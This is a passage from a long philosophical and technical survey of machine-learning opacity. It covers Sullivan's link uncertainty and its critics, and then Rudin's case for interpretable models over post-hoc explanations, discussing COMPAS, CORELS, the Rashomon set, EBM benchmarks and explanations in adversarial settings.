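### Why hidden steps may be harmless

Sullivan's other example is a program that computes factorials, such as 7! = 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 5,040. A recursive program treats 7! as 7 × 6!, then 6! as 6 × 5!, and postpones all the multiplications until it reaches 1. An iterative program keeps a running product and updates it at each step. Both return 5,040, so a climate modeller whose program needs 7! can explain a climate pattern without knowing which one she used.

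Sullivan uses the term "implementation black box" for this kind of ignorance, in which people know what a program does but not how it does it. Schelling's model can contain such boxes too. A social scientist can learn from the segregated result without knowing the programming language or the path a particular coin took across the board.

Sullivan still thinks scientists need some knowledge of the model. If people knew only that scattered dots went into Schelling's model and clustered dots came out, they could not use it to explain segregation, because they wouldn't know that a preference about neighbours had produced the clusters. She thinks scientists already know enough about neural networks. They choose the architecture and training procedure, test the result on new cases, and can check it roughly with saliency maps. If a network still fails to give them understanding, she concludes, the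 cause must be link uncertainty.

### Three networks, equally opaque

To support this conclusion, Sullivan compares three networks that she considers equally opaque.

Researchers at Mount Sinai trained the "deep patient" network on the medical records of more than 700,000 people. They tested its predictions of 78 conditions, including severe diabetes and schizophrenia, on 76,214 patients. Sullivan reports that it raised predictive accuracy by 15%. One of its developers, Joel Dudley, said that "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work".

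The network did unexpectedly badly at predicting diabetes without complications. Its developers suspected that the frequency of diabetes tests was little help in predicting the disease, because doctors screen for it at routine check-ups. Sullivan takes this to suggest that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. She concludes that the network shows how it is possible to predict many diseases from records and points to correlations worth investigating, but can't yet explain why people fall ill.

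The second network classifies photographs of moles as melanoma or healthy, and its developers claimed that it outperformed dermatologists. Link uncertainty is much lower here because doctors already have extensive evidence connecting a mole's appearance with cancer. Sullivan thinks the network can therefore help doctors understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy. Its developers trained it mainly on images of white skin, so she limits this claim to patients the network suits.

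At the other extreme, Wang and Kosinski trained a network to distinguish gay from straight people in photographs from dating websites. Given five pictures each of one gay and one straight person, it correctly identified which was which 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. These are AUC figures, like the 0.9540 in the study of criminals' faces. Wang and Kosinski took the result to support a theory that traces sexual orientation to hormone exposure before birth and predicts that gay people have gender-atypical faces. But the network relied partly on grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, which have nothing to do with hormones before birth. Other evidence also counts against the theory. Sullivan concludes that the network gives no understanding of why sexual orientations differ.

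The ranking is convincing, and it shows that evidence for the link matters. It can't show that opacity is harmless, because opacity is the same in all three cases. To show that, Sullivan would need to compare models that differ in opacity but have equally good evidence for the link.

Much of the understanding in the melanoma case seems to come from dermatology, which would exist without the network. Sullivan adds that the network might find new visual patterns associated with disease. But a dermatologist can investigate a new pattern only after someone has worked out which pattern the network uses, and that requires a model claim.

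### Why a network is unlike a factorial routine

The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart split Sullivan's position into two theses. The positive thesis is that scientists can understand a phenomenon with a model only if the model is suitably linked to that phenomenon. The negative thesis is that they don't need to understand the model any better than they do now. Räz and Beisbart don't dispute the positive thesis, but they reject the negative one.

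They first argue that the climate modeller can ignore the factorial routine's inner steps because she knows exactly which function it computes. A short rule defines the factorial of every whole number, and a programmer can prove that both routines follow it.

Someone who uses a network to read handwritten digits doesn't know what it computes in the way that the climate modeller knows what the climate model computes. In Creel's terms, the network's user lacks functional transparency. For 28-by-28-pixel black-and-white images, there are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible inputs, and the standard collection has labels for 70,000. People can recognise digits, but nobody can write down the rule that assigns the correct digit to every image. The function that the network computes is no easier to state, and it differs from the correct one wherever the network makes a mistake.

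Schelling's model also differs from a network because he chose its rule himself, and the rule expresses a simple story about people who move when they are clearly in the minority. Training produces a network's rules, which involve too many numbers for anyone to summarise in a story.

Sullivan can answer that the user does know the network's task, which is to read digits. But a user can know the task developers set without knowing what the network learned to do. For example, developers set the pneumonia model the task of predicting the risk of death, and it learned to lower its estimate of that risk for patients with asthma.

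Räz and Beisbart's main argument is that if scientists don't know why a network succeeds, it may be succeeding through correlations unconnected with the causes of the phenomenon. Scientists would then be wrong to read an explanation into it. Räz and Beisbart cite an experiment in which computer scientists randomly shuffled the labels on training images. The networks still fitted the training images, which they could do only by memorising them. Networks of the same kind trained on the true labels classify new images well, and theorists have not fully explained the difference.

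They hope theorists can prove limits on how badly a network will do on new cases, and think a network with such a guarantee would probably not rely on spurious correlations. This seems too hopeful, because the pneumonia model could have met such a guarantee for new patients under the same care while still relying on asthma.

One could object that a model's reliance on a misleading feature is a case of link uncertainty, which Sullivan already allows for. Räz and Beisbart reply that people often don't know which features the network uses, and that this is ignorance about the model. They add, surely rightly, that ignorance about the model can't be neatly separated from link uncertainty. A researcher who doesn't know that a model relies on asthma doesn't know to look for evidence about asthma, and she can find out which links to test by learning more about the model.

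They also object to one of Sullivan's how-possibly explanations, the deep patient network. Schelling's board identifies a candidate cause of segregation, whereas the network, as Sullivan describes it, shows that schizophrenia can be predicted from medical records but doesn't identify a candidate cause of it.

Their verdict on the negative thesis depends on the kind of understanding. A network can add to objectual understanding by revealing how the parts of a domain vary together, so the thesis is plausible for that kind. But they argue that it is false for explanatory understanding, which requires something close to a correct account of why the phenomenon happens.

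### What explanatory understanding would take

In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart asks under what conditions a scientist can understand why something happened from a network's prediction of it. His example is a group of 32 networks that forecast global weather almost as well as a leading conventional model, although their developers built almost no knowledge of the weather into them.

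His conditions resemble the traditional definition of knowledge. The scientist must have an explanation, which he takes to be an argument concluding that the event would occur and including something like a law, a cause or a mechanism. The explanation must be broadly correct. She must accept it with justification and be able to reason with it, for example by working out what would have happened if the air had been drier.

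Suppose the network correctly forecasts a thunderstorm. Beisbart sets out its prediction as an argument:

1. This morning the temperature, pressure and other inputs had the values *x*.
2. The later values depend on the earlier ones according to the function *f*, which is whatever the network computes.
3. So the later values will be *y*.

The scientist may have good reason to believe each line, but she can't tell whether the second line contains the laws of the atmosphere or only a large set of correlations. So she has no explanation that she could accept or reason with, even if the network contains one. She is like someone who trusts that Berta knows where the party is but doesn't know where it is herself.

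A conventional weather simulation also takes more steps than anyone can follow, so it is opaque by Humphreys' definition. But its programmers wrote the equations of fluid motion into it and know that those equations help produce the forecast. With a network, scientists lack a description of what it does in terms of air, heat and pressure. Beisbart concludes that this is the problem with networks, rather than the number of hidden steps.

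Florian Boge distinguishes two dimensions of opacity that fit this contrast. People may not know how a model computes its outputs, and they may not know what it has learned about its subject. A simulation is mainly opaque in the first way, while a typical network is opaque in both. Beisbart reports that Boge thinks networks impair understanding because their internal variables and parameters don't represent anything about the thing modelled. In a simulation of the atmosphere, one number stands for the pressure at a certain place, but a single weight in a network doesn't seem to stand for anything in the atmosphere.

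Beisbart thinks a network's variables may still carry explanatory information. Researchers trained a network on the orbits of the planets and then recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it. But they had built much of Newton's mechanics into the network's design, and Beisbart calls such cases "explanation in, explanation out".

One case Beisbart discusses gives Sullivan considerable support. Knüsel and Baumberger trained a model on past temperatures and on changes in the flow of energy into the atmosphere. The model reproduced the observed warming when they included the human contribution to those changes, but not when they left it out. Beisbart accepts that researchers can use such a comparison to identify a partial cause without knowing in detail how the model works internally.

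He attaches two conditions. The model must get the relation between input and output right, and the input must not change together with another cause that the model omits. Climate scientists can judge whether these conditions hold because they already know a lot about the climate. The comparison also identifies only one cause and doesn't show how emissions warm the air.

This case suggests a middle position, in which explanatory understanding may require people to know what a model's outputs depend on, but not to follow its calculations. The researchers did need to know that the model's output depends on the human contribution, and they established this by changing an input and observing the result.

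### Sullivan's replies

Sullivan has moved some way towards this position. In *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, Sullivan answers Michael Tamir and Elay Shech, who agree that some of a model's details are irrelevant, just as it doesn't matter whether a map is in red or blue ink. But they think other details belong in a separate category, like the connections between places on a map.

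Sullivan replies that whether a detail is relevant depends on what a person wants to understand. A passenger needs a program that draws the New York subway to connect the stations correctly, but can ignore how it calculates the connections. The choice of programming language matters to an engineer who wants to know how a model will behave in use. Sullivan says the language is certainly irrelevant to scientists who study a real-world phenomenon, but she allows that knowing which features the model relies on becomes more important for them. She now says the remaining question is which aspects of the model people must know to reduce link uncertainty in a given case.

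This concedes more than she suggests. If researchers sometimes need to know a network's important features before they can establish the link, then opacity can prevent understanding by keeping link uncertainty high. She can still say that link uncertainty is what blocks understanding, but she can't say that opacity is irrelevant.

Tamir and Shech also distinguish two kinds of link uncertainty. The data and model may fail to represent what scientists want to study, or there may be too little empirical evidence connecting the model to their subject. Sullivan largely welcomes the distinction. In her view, the pneumonia model had found a real empirical link, but its data did not represent what researchers needed to know for planning treatment.

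The two sides disagree more deeply about what a model helps people understand. Tamir and Shech propose that it helps them understand the relationships between features in the data, and consider it inappropriate to expect causal explanations as well. Sullivan answers that scientists use those relationships as a means to understand the world. In her view, the network "induces" an explanation, rather than being one itself, by suggesting a causal hypothesis that researchers then support with other evidence. This describes much scientific work well, but it treats the network roughly as a clue. A detective can use a footprint without knowing every detail of how it formed, but she has to be able to read it. Researchers likewise have to get a hypothesis out of the network before they can test it.

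In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan addresses the worry that networks are too unlike the world to represent it. The melanoma network's developers, for example, resized its input images to 299 by 299 pixels and turned them into arrays of numbers. Tamir and Shech suggest that such distortions can undermine representation. Sullivan compares the network with a photograph of Barack Obama in inverted colours. It looks less like him than an ordinary photograph does, but anyone who knows about the inversion can draw the same conclusions from it. Following the philosopher James Nguyen, she holds that a model represents something if people can translate facts about the model into true claims about that thing.

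For the melanoma network, the translation has two steps. An explanation method turns the network's weights into features that people can understand, such as differences in pigmentation. A scientist then turns a fact about those features into a claim about moles, such as that these differences may indicate melanoma. Sullivan uses the same approach to answer Boge, arguing that a network's internal numbers don't need to be meaningful individually as long as people can translate facts about the network at a higher level.

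She admits that nobody may know the right translation for a particular network, and that this may be where opacity starts to matter. She also warns that explanation methods are themselves simplified models and can fail. Researchers have to test whether their explanations are faithful to the original model.

In the same paper she compares networks with "toy models", such as Schelling's, which leave out or distort most of what they describe. Some networks, for example, treat all their inputs as independent, although the symptoms of a disease are not. She proposes asking whether such distortions interfere with what people want to learn, rather than how closely a network resembles the world. This is a sensible test, but she leaves the question of when distortions interfere for later work.

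### A good fit with an unknown mechanism

Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks the comparison with toy models is mistaken. People who train a network have plenty of data but usually lack a mechanism, which is the reverse of Schelling's situation. Jensen argues that the main obstacle to understanding is mechanism uncertainty, or not knowing what causal processes produce the dependencies the network has learned.

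She therefore compares networks with phenomenological models, which describe a regularity without saying what produces it. Kepler's laws, for example, described the paths of the planets decades before Newton explained them by gravity. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, make a similar comparison and argue that people who build machine learning models mostly don't draw on theories from the field where the models will be used.

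A model can fit the data well even when the mechanism behind the data is unknown. Suppose the blood level of a protein and the severity of a disease have a correlation of 0.6, with both measured in standard deviations. A linear model will predict that a patient whose protein level is one unit lower has a severity 0.6 units lower. At least three mechanisms could produce this correlation, and they do not all imply the same change in severity if a drug lowers the protein and affects nothing else.

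| Mechanism | Predicted difference in severity when a patient's protein is 1 unit lower | Change in severity when a drug lowers protein by 1 unit |
|---|---|---|
| The protein causes the disease | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| The disease raises the protein | −0.6 | 0 |
| An infection causes both | −0.6 | 0 |

More patients of the same kind would make the estimate of 0.6 more precise without showing which row is true. Inspecting the model wouldn't help either, because it has only one weight, which is already visible. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, argues that this situation is usual in the settings where modern machine learning does best, which have large numbers of indirect measurements. Many incompatible mechanisms would produce almost the same relationships in the data, so neither successful prediction nor a coherent explanation shows that anyone has discovered the mechanism.

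Sullivan might say that mechanism uncertainty is the same as link uncertainty, since she asks for evidence connecting the "causes or dependencies" that a model uncovers with those in the world. If that evidence must concern causes, mechanism uncertainty is part of link uncertainty. But if evidence of a correlation is enough, the link in the protein example is strong even though the mechanism is unknown. Beisbart makes the same complaint about her definition, noting that strong evidence that a network tracks correlations does not explain them.

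Jensen's separate term is useful because the two problems need different research. If a hospital's network may have learned when doctors order tests, its developers need better records or records from other hospitals. If the correlation is real but its cause is unknown, researchers probably have to run an experiment.

Her comparison fits some networks better than others. A phenomenological model has to describe the phenomenon well, but the network trained on dating photographs partly described grooming. Scientists need evidence that the data are about what they want to study before they can treat the mechanism as the only thing missing.

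### Disagreements about facts and about a word

Part of this dispute is about the word "understanding". Sullivan and her critics agree that the deep patient network predicts many diseases, that it can suggest hypotheses, and that nobody can use it on its own to explain why a patient fell ill. Sullivan is willing to call predicting diseases and suggesting hypotheses a kind of understanding, while Räz and Beisbart reserve explanatory understanding for something closer to explaining why a patient fell ill. No further fact about the network would settle which usage is better. The choice between "link uncertainty" and "mechanism uncertainty" is also partly verbal, but it marks a real distinction.

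Other disagreements are factual. Sullivan thought in 2022 that saliency maps and similar checks tell scientists enough about a network to make understanding possible. Räz and Beisbart think these checks tell them too little. Researchers can investigate who is right by testing whether the maps match what networks compute.

Another open question is whether predictive success alone can show that a network has found an explanation. Beisbart finds it plausible that a network that made correct predictions over an extremely wide range of cases would have to be tracking laws, causes or a mechanism. But he thinks the networks he discusses work in ranges narrow enough for correlations to suffice. He doesn't say how wide the range would have to be.

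There is also a factual dispute about whether scientists must sacrifice explanation for accuracy. Buijsman (2023), in *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, quotes López-Rubio and Ratti's view that molecular biologists who want the best predictive performance can't, even in principle, work out full mechanistic explanations. This seems too strong if it rules out using an accurate network to choose which mechanism to look for and then studying that mechanism in the laboratory. It is more plausible as a claim about what explanations biologists can get from the network itself.

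Ratti argued in 2026 that opacity impairs some scientific goals but not others. The psychiatrist, for example, can use a well-tested network to establish that medical records contain early signs of schizophrenia, however opaque it is. But to prevent the disease, she has to find out which signs the network relies on and then whether any of them is a cause.

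## Should models be interpretable by design, or explained afterwards?

A psychiatrist who wants to know which signs of schizophrenia an opaque network relies on could apply a post-hoc method to it or replace it with a model she can read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* for replacement wherever a decision has serious consequences for people. She uses "explanation" to mean an account of how a model works, not how the world works, so her argument is about model claims.

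### Rudin's argument

Many post-hoc methods build a second, simpler model that imitates the opaque one. If the imitation gave the same output as the original for every input, a hospital could use the simple model and discard the opaque one. So if the hospital still needs the opaque model, the two must give different outputs for some inputs. Rudin argues that if an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, users can trust neither the explanation nor the model, because they can't be certain which cases the explanation gets wrong.

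She adds that an imitation may misrepresent how the original model works even if their outputs are nearly identical. Her example is the news organisation ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts used to predict whether a defendant would be arrested again. ProPublica built a linear model of the scores, with race as an input, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, and that because these correlate with race, an imitation can use race to reproduce scores that COMPAS computed without it. Anyone with the scores and the later arrest records can check separately whether COMPAS makes more mistakes about black defendants.

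Rudin's remaining premise is that an interpretable model predicts about as well as an opaque one for many problems with tabular data, in which each column is a meaningful quantity such as age or number of previous arrests. If so, a court loses little accuracy by using the interpretable model. The model also serves as its own explanation, which is faithful because it is the calculation itself.

The point about imitations is weaker than it seems, because an explanation can be true without being complete. "This applicant would have got the loan with €10,000 more income" may be exactly true of a bank's model, but it could not replace the model. The 90% argument also sets too high a standard, since doctors rely on blood tests that are sometimes wrong. An explanation that is right nine times in ten is useful evidence if someone has measured that figure and a mistake would not do too much harm.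 Rudin's case therefore depends mainly on whether an equally accurate readable model exists. If one does, it is hard to see why a court should accept even a small risk of a false explanation.

### COMPAS and a short rule list

Rudin compares COMPAS with a model that the CORELS algorithm learned from records in Broward County, Florida. The whole model is a rule that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three, and predicts no arrest for everyone else. She reports that the model's true and false positive rates are similar to those of COMPAS, but doesn't give the figures.

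CORELS looks for the rule list *f* that minimises

(share of training cases that *f* gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules in *f*)

The number λ is the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to justify including it. Suppose a three-rule list is wrong 33% of the time and a ten-rule list 30% of the time. With the penalties added, their totals are 0.36 and 0.40, so CORELS selects the shorter one. Trying every possible list would take far too long, but mathematical results allow the algorithm to exclude huge numbers of lists without trying them. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute. Older methods add one condition at a time and may end up with 200 conditions where five would do. Comparisons that use only those methods can therefore make readable models look worse than they are.

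A short rule list has practical advantages too. COMPAS can require more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If clerks mistype 1% of entries independently, about 73% of 130-entry forms will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of three-entry forms. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Anyone who reads the rule list can see that it ignores seriousness too, and can see and object to the fact that it treats young men differently from young women.

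However, the comparison is weak evidence about complexity. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if its owner published the formula. The example shows that a court could replace a secret formula with a public one and lose little accuracy, but not that three rules can match the best opaque model anyone could train. For that claim, Rudin relies on other studies, which found interpretable and standard machine learning methods about equally accurate at predicting recidivism.

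### Why an accurate simple model may exist

Rudin's general reason for expecting accurate simple models is the Rashomon set. Let *F* be a class of models, *L(f)* the error of model *f* on the data, and *f\** the model in *F* with the lowest error. For a chosen margin ε, the Rashomon set is

R(ε) = { *f* in *F* : *L(f)* ≤ *L(f\*)* + ε }

Suppose a hospital compares five models that predict which patients will need intensive care, and sets ε at one percentage point. One uses boosted trees, which are many small decision trees whose predictions are added together, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it.

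| Model | Errors among 1,000 patients | Error rate | In the Rashomon set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 100 | 10.0% | Yes |
| Neural network | 103 | 10.3% | Yes |
| Rule list A: age, oxygen level | 108 | 10.8% | Yes |
| Rule list B: breathing rate, kidney function | 109 | 10.9% | Yes |
| Single rule: age | 140 | 14.0% | No |

Rule list A makes eight more errors than the boosted trees. A difference this small could easily be due to chance, unless the two models are wrong about nearly the same patients. If the difference is real, a hospital with 50,000 such patients a year would make 400 more mistakes a year by choosing the list, and would have to decide whether being able to read the model is worth the extra mistakes.

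Rudin argues that a large and varied Rashomon set probably contains some functions that simpler ones can approximate well. To see roughly why size matters, suppose *F* contains 1,000 simple models, and each independently has a probability *p* of being in the Rashomon set, where *p* is the set's share of *F*. The chance that the set contains at least one simple model is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^1000, which is about 10% if *p* is 0.01% and over 99% if *p* is 0.5%.

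The calculation treats simple models as a random sample of the class, but they are not. No short rule about individual pixels comes close to recognising a dog, so the Rashomon set for photographs could be enormous and still contain no such rule. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, cite work by Lesia Semenova and others showing that a large Rashomon set is more likely to contain interpretable models. This is a good reason to look for a simple model before settling for an opaque one, but researchers can establish that a simple model exists only by searching for it.

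The lists in a large set can also disagree about many individual patients. List A is wrong about 108 of the 1,000 patients and List B about 109. If those are all different people, the lists disagree about 217 patients, more than one in five. A doctor who understands both lists perfectly still can't use their accuracy to choose between them.

### The pneumonia model again

In Rich Caruana's pneumonia case, the team noticed the misleading link between asthma and low risk because a rule-learning method had produced it as an explicit rule. They decided not to use a more accurate neural network on patients because it had been trained on the same records and had probably learned the same pattern. It might also have learned others that nobody would notice.

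Caruana and his colleagues later returned to the problem with a generalised additive model, which gives each feature its own curve and adds the results:

log-odds of death = β₀ + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + *f*₃(blood pressure) + ...

A doctor can plot every term. If having asthma contributes −0.7, she can see that it roughly halves the odds of death, recognise this as the effect of more aggressive treatment, and ask the developers to set the term to zero. That may not fully remove the problem, because other entries linked to asthma, such as an inhaler prescription, could carry part of the same effect.

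A post-hoc method could also have exposed the pattern if someone had thought to change the asthma entry and watch the output. Even Rudin says an explanation method would have revealed that one network relied on the word "portable" in X-rays. But with an additive model, a doctor can check every term without first suspecting any of them. This is the best reason to prefer interpretable design for finding unexpected mistakes, though it weakens as the number of terms grows into the hundreds.

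### Accuracy on tabular data in 2025 and 2026

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretability necessarily reduces accuracy. Rudin and colleagues say there is no scientific evidence of a general trade-off, although they accept that very small models almost always lose some accuracy. They also object to tests on a fixed dataset, because in practice people who can read a model often find faults in the data and correct them. When Rudin helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on the same data. Reading the results and reprocessing the data led to much larger improvements.

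Methods are still easiest to compare on fixed datasets. The most prominent readable competitor to boosted trees is the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), an additive model developed at Microsoft Research. It uses boosting to learn a curve for each feature, and it can add terms for pairs of features, such as age and blood pressure. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) reproduces benchmark results from the documentation of InterpretML, the software package that provides EBMs. The results are AUCs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

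| Dataset | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost (boosted trees) | EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.907 | 0.903 | 0.927 | 0.928 |
| Heart disease | 0.895 | 0.890 | 0.851 | 0.898 |
| Credit card fraud | 0.979 | 0.950 | 0.981 | 0.981 |

The EBM equals or slightly beats the opaque models on all three datasets, and on heart disease plain logistic regression does almost as well. But these results cover only three datasets and come from the package's own documentation. When Liyanage and Thayasivam trained the EBM themselves, its AUC for heart disease was 0.887, below the published figure for logistic regression. A model with a high AUC can also make serious errors. In their fraud test, the EBM had an AUC of 0.983 but missed 26 of 123 fraudulent transactions.

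Single decision trees perform worse. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes boosting and similar ways of combining trees as reducing interpretability but greatly improving performance. This is compatible with the EBM results, because a tree has to fit everything into one sequence of questions, while an additive model can give each feature a detailed curve. So the claim that interpretable models are as accurate may hold for additive models but not for a tree small enough to print on a card. Optimal trees, which developers find by minimising error and size together, as CORELS does, should narrow the gap, but the comparison that Liyanage and Thayasivam reproduce doesn't include them.

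It also doesn't include tabular foundation models, which are now the stronger competition. Developers train one large network on many tables in advance. A user then gives it a new table with some labelled rows, and the network predicts the missing labels without further training. *TabTune* (2025) reports that these models are typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees, though its average accuracies (85–88% for foundation models and 83–86% for boosted trees) suggest the lower end of that range. It also says boosted trees may still be preferable for large, well-labelled problems. If an EBM only equals boosted trees, choosing it over a foundation model could mean about 20 fewer correct predictions per 1,000. Rudin's claim that there is no significant difference is therefore harder to defend now than it was in 2018.

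Researchers are also trying to make these networks readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) describes GAMformer, a foundation model that produces the curves of an additive model in one step. The paper's own method uses kernel regression, which predicts by averaging the outcomes of known cases, giving more weight to those most like the new case. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026) uses local linear models instead.

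In these designs, "interpretable" may describe only part of the process. With GAMformer, a doctor can read the finished curves, but an opaque network produced them. With kernel regression, she can see which past patients influenced a prediction, but if a network determines which patients count as similar, she may not know what they have in common. GAMformer's curves may satisfy a developer who wants to know how the model turns inputs into outputs, but not one who wants to know why training produced those curves.

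### Images and language

Pixels and words have little meaning on their own, so a short list of rules about them is neither accurate nor informative. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks have the advantage on such data, but argue that developers can make these networks interpretable. One design, by Chaofan Chen and others, adds a layer that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. To identify a clay-coloured sparrow, the network matches the bird's head, throat and feathers with stored examples, then adds up the similarities to reach its answer. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the networks they are based on.

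The comparisons are part of the network's calculation, which is an advantage over a saliency map. Rudin points out that a saliency map may highlight the same area of a picture as evidence for both a Siberian husky and a flute. But the new layer sits at the end of an ordinary deep network, whose earlier layers determine what counts as similar. A birdwatcher can see that the network matched two heads without knowing whether it used shape, colour or lighting. Rudin and colleagues distinguish partially from fully interpretable models, and this network is only partially interpretable.

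No fully interpretable model is competitive at recognising ordinary photographs, and the gap is wider for language. Nobody has a readable set of rules that can translate or answer open-ended questions as well as a large language model. Anyone who wants those abilities has to study an opaque model after training or do without an account of how it works. Rudin and colleagues reply that some tasks don't need such an account. They think interpretability is probably unnecessary when a program outlines the chambers of the heart and a doctor can check and correct the outline.

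### Explanations as idealisations

When the only accurate models are opaque, the case for explaining them afterwards depends on whether an imperfect explanation can give any understanding of them. Critics call such explanations rationalisations because the model used to explain the original computes something different and sometimes produces different outputs, so it gives a false impression of understanding. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, the philosopher Will Fleisher (2022) accepts that the two models differ in these ways but argues that this doesn't prevent understanding, because scientists routinely learn from inaccurate models.

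His main example is the ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, which relates a gas's pressure and volume to its amount and temperature. The theory behind it treats molecules as taking up negligible space and exerting no attraction on one another. Real molecules do take up space and attract one another, and the van der Waals equation is more accurate because it accounts for both. Yet a student who learns the simpler law understands something new about why heating a sealed container raises the pressure.

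Fleisher thinks LIME works in a similar way. Its linear model is simple enough to follow, and it gives some features no influence, which marks them as unimportant to the case. It also covers only small changes to the input, the ones a loan applicant could most easily make. Biologists simplify more drastically when they explain why vampire bats share food with hungry neighbours. Their model has an infinite population that reproduces asexually, and these false assumptions make it easier to see how returning favours benefits each bat in the long run.

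The comparison with the gas law shows that an explanation doesn't have to match a model perfectly, but it is less clear whether it justifies using LIME. Physicists know roughly when the gas law fails, but someone reading a LIME explanation rarely knows how far beyond her own case it holds. A physicist also knows that the law's assumption of no attraction between molecules is deliberately false, whereas an applicant who reads that her age had no influence will probably believe it. Fleisher accepts that some misrepresentations are simply mistakes, and says a good idealisation should also fit the evidence. The comparison therefore supports an explanation method only if the method passes tests of its faithfulness to the model.

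Fleisher also holds that a bank that refuses someone a loan owes them the true reason. If the bank says it was their income, income must have driven the decision. An approximation that helps a developer find faults in a model may therefore be inadequate for the person whose application the model rejected.

### Mediated understanding

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that critics overlook what scientists use explanations for. Rudin asks how well a post-hoc explanation matches the opaque model it explains, but Oh thinks a scientist should care more about what the explanation helps her discover about the natural phenomenon the model was trained to approximate.

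Oh uses the term "mediated understanding" for a process in which researchers use an explanation to find a pattern in the model, form a hypothesis from that pattern, and test the hypothesis against nature. What they already know guides their choice of explanation method, and the results may lead them to change it. Oh adds a principle of "bounded factivity", which requires researchers to state the limits within which they take an explanation to be true.

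His example is a study by Lukas Klein and colleagues of pancreas tissue from people with and without type 2 diabetes. Researchers have traditionally focused on beta cells, which make insulin, but the best model relied more on other cells and on nerve structures. Explanations of the models also highlighted fat cells near the islets, the clusters of hormone-producing cells. Klein and colleagues then measured the distances and found that islets were significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes, after allowing for age, sex and body mass index. They suggested that the fat cells may affect the islets through chemical signals.

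This is a strong defence of post-hoc explanation as a source of ideas. The finding about distance is based on tissue measurements, so it would hold even if the explanation had misdescribed the model. For the same reason, the finding doesn't show that the explanation was faithful. A false account of a model can lead to a true discovery by luck, but a method that produced many false leads would waste a laboratory's time. Oh acknowledges that he relies on one case and hasn't said how to measure whether an explanation is sufficiently bounded.

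Oh also argues that interpretable models and post-hoc explanations are in the same position, because one simplifies the world and the other simplifies a model. But someone who uses a post-hoc explanation to learn about the world has to worry about both simplifications. Suppose an opaque model gives the right yes-or-no diagnosis for 95% of patients, and a simple imitation agrees with it for 90%. The imitation is then right for between 85% and 95% of patients, depending on how many of the disagreements fall on the model's mistakes. A rule list trained directly on the patients might do better. Oh's defence is most persuasive when no such list comes close to the opaque model's accuracy, as with images of tissue.

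### Explanations from an interested party

The philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that interpretability is the right goal. She finds the concept unclear, and argues that people want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justified belief or protection from discrimination, which they may be able to get by other means. Fleisher responds to the first objection by defining a model as interpretable to a person if that person can understand it well enough, but this doesn't address the second. For example, an authority that wants to know whether a bank treats equally qualified men and women differently can compare the bank's decisions, and may learn more from them than from an explanation of the model.

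Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, reach a similar conclusion about disputes. In a cooperative setting, such as debugging or scientific research, the provider and recipient of an explanation both want it to be informative. Their interests conflict in an adversarial setting. For example, a bank that has to explain rejecting an application has a reason to choose an explanation that is hard to contest, because the applicant may use it to challenge the decision.

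The bank may be able to mislead an applicant without lying. Suppose that, under its model, any one of three changes would have got her the loan: €10,000 more income, five more years at her address, or a different nationality. The bank can tell her about the first and omit the third. What it tells her is faithful to the model, so a test of faithfulness would not expose the omission. This limits the earlier reply to Rudin that an incomplete explanation can be true. A true but partial account may be enough among people with a shared aim, but an opponent can choose which part to reveal.

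Bordt and colleagues argue that because local explanations are ambiguous, the provider can influence them in many ways without being detected. Outsiders can at best check that an explanation is consistent with the decision. Those with enough access to the model to do more would usually learn more by testing its decisions directly. If society is unwilling to leave the provider any discretion, Bordt and colleagues see no solution but to forbid opaque models and favour interpretable or otherwise constrained ones.

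Interpretable design alone doesn't solve the problem, though, because a bank can keep a simple model secret. COMPAS was apparently simple, but defendants couldn't examine it because it was secret. The applicant needs access to the model, and she or her adviser must be able to read it.

Rudin suggests two rules to address the incentives. The stricter rule would ban an opaque model from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker rule would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. The weaker rule seems the better starting point, since it would produce the evidence needed to apply the stricter one. But a company selling an opaque model would still have little reason to search hard for an interpretable alternative, so someone independent should be able to repeat the search.

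### What a simple equation says about the world

A readable model gives people much better grounds for claims about the model, but not necessarily for claims about the world, even in physics, where many established laws are short equations. In *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, the engineers Rowan and Doostan (2025) find that most research using machine learning to discover such equations from data equates interpretability with sparsity, meaning a compact formula made of familiar functions.

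Their counterexample is a beam fixed at one end. Suppose an algorithm finds that a force *F* at the free end moves it by

*u* = λ₁*F* − λ₂*F*²

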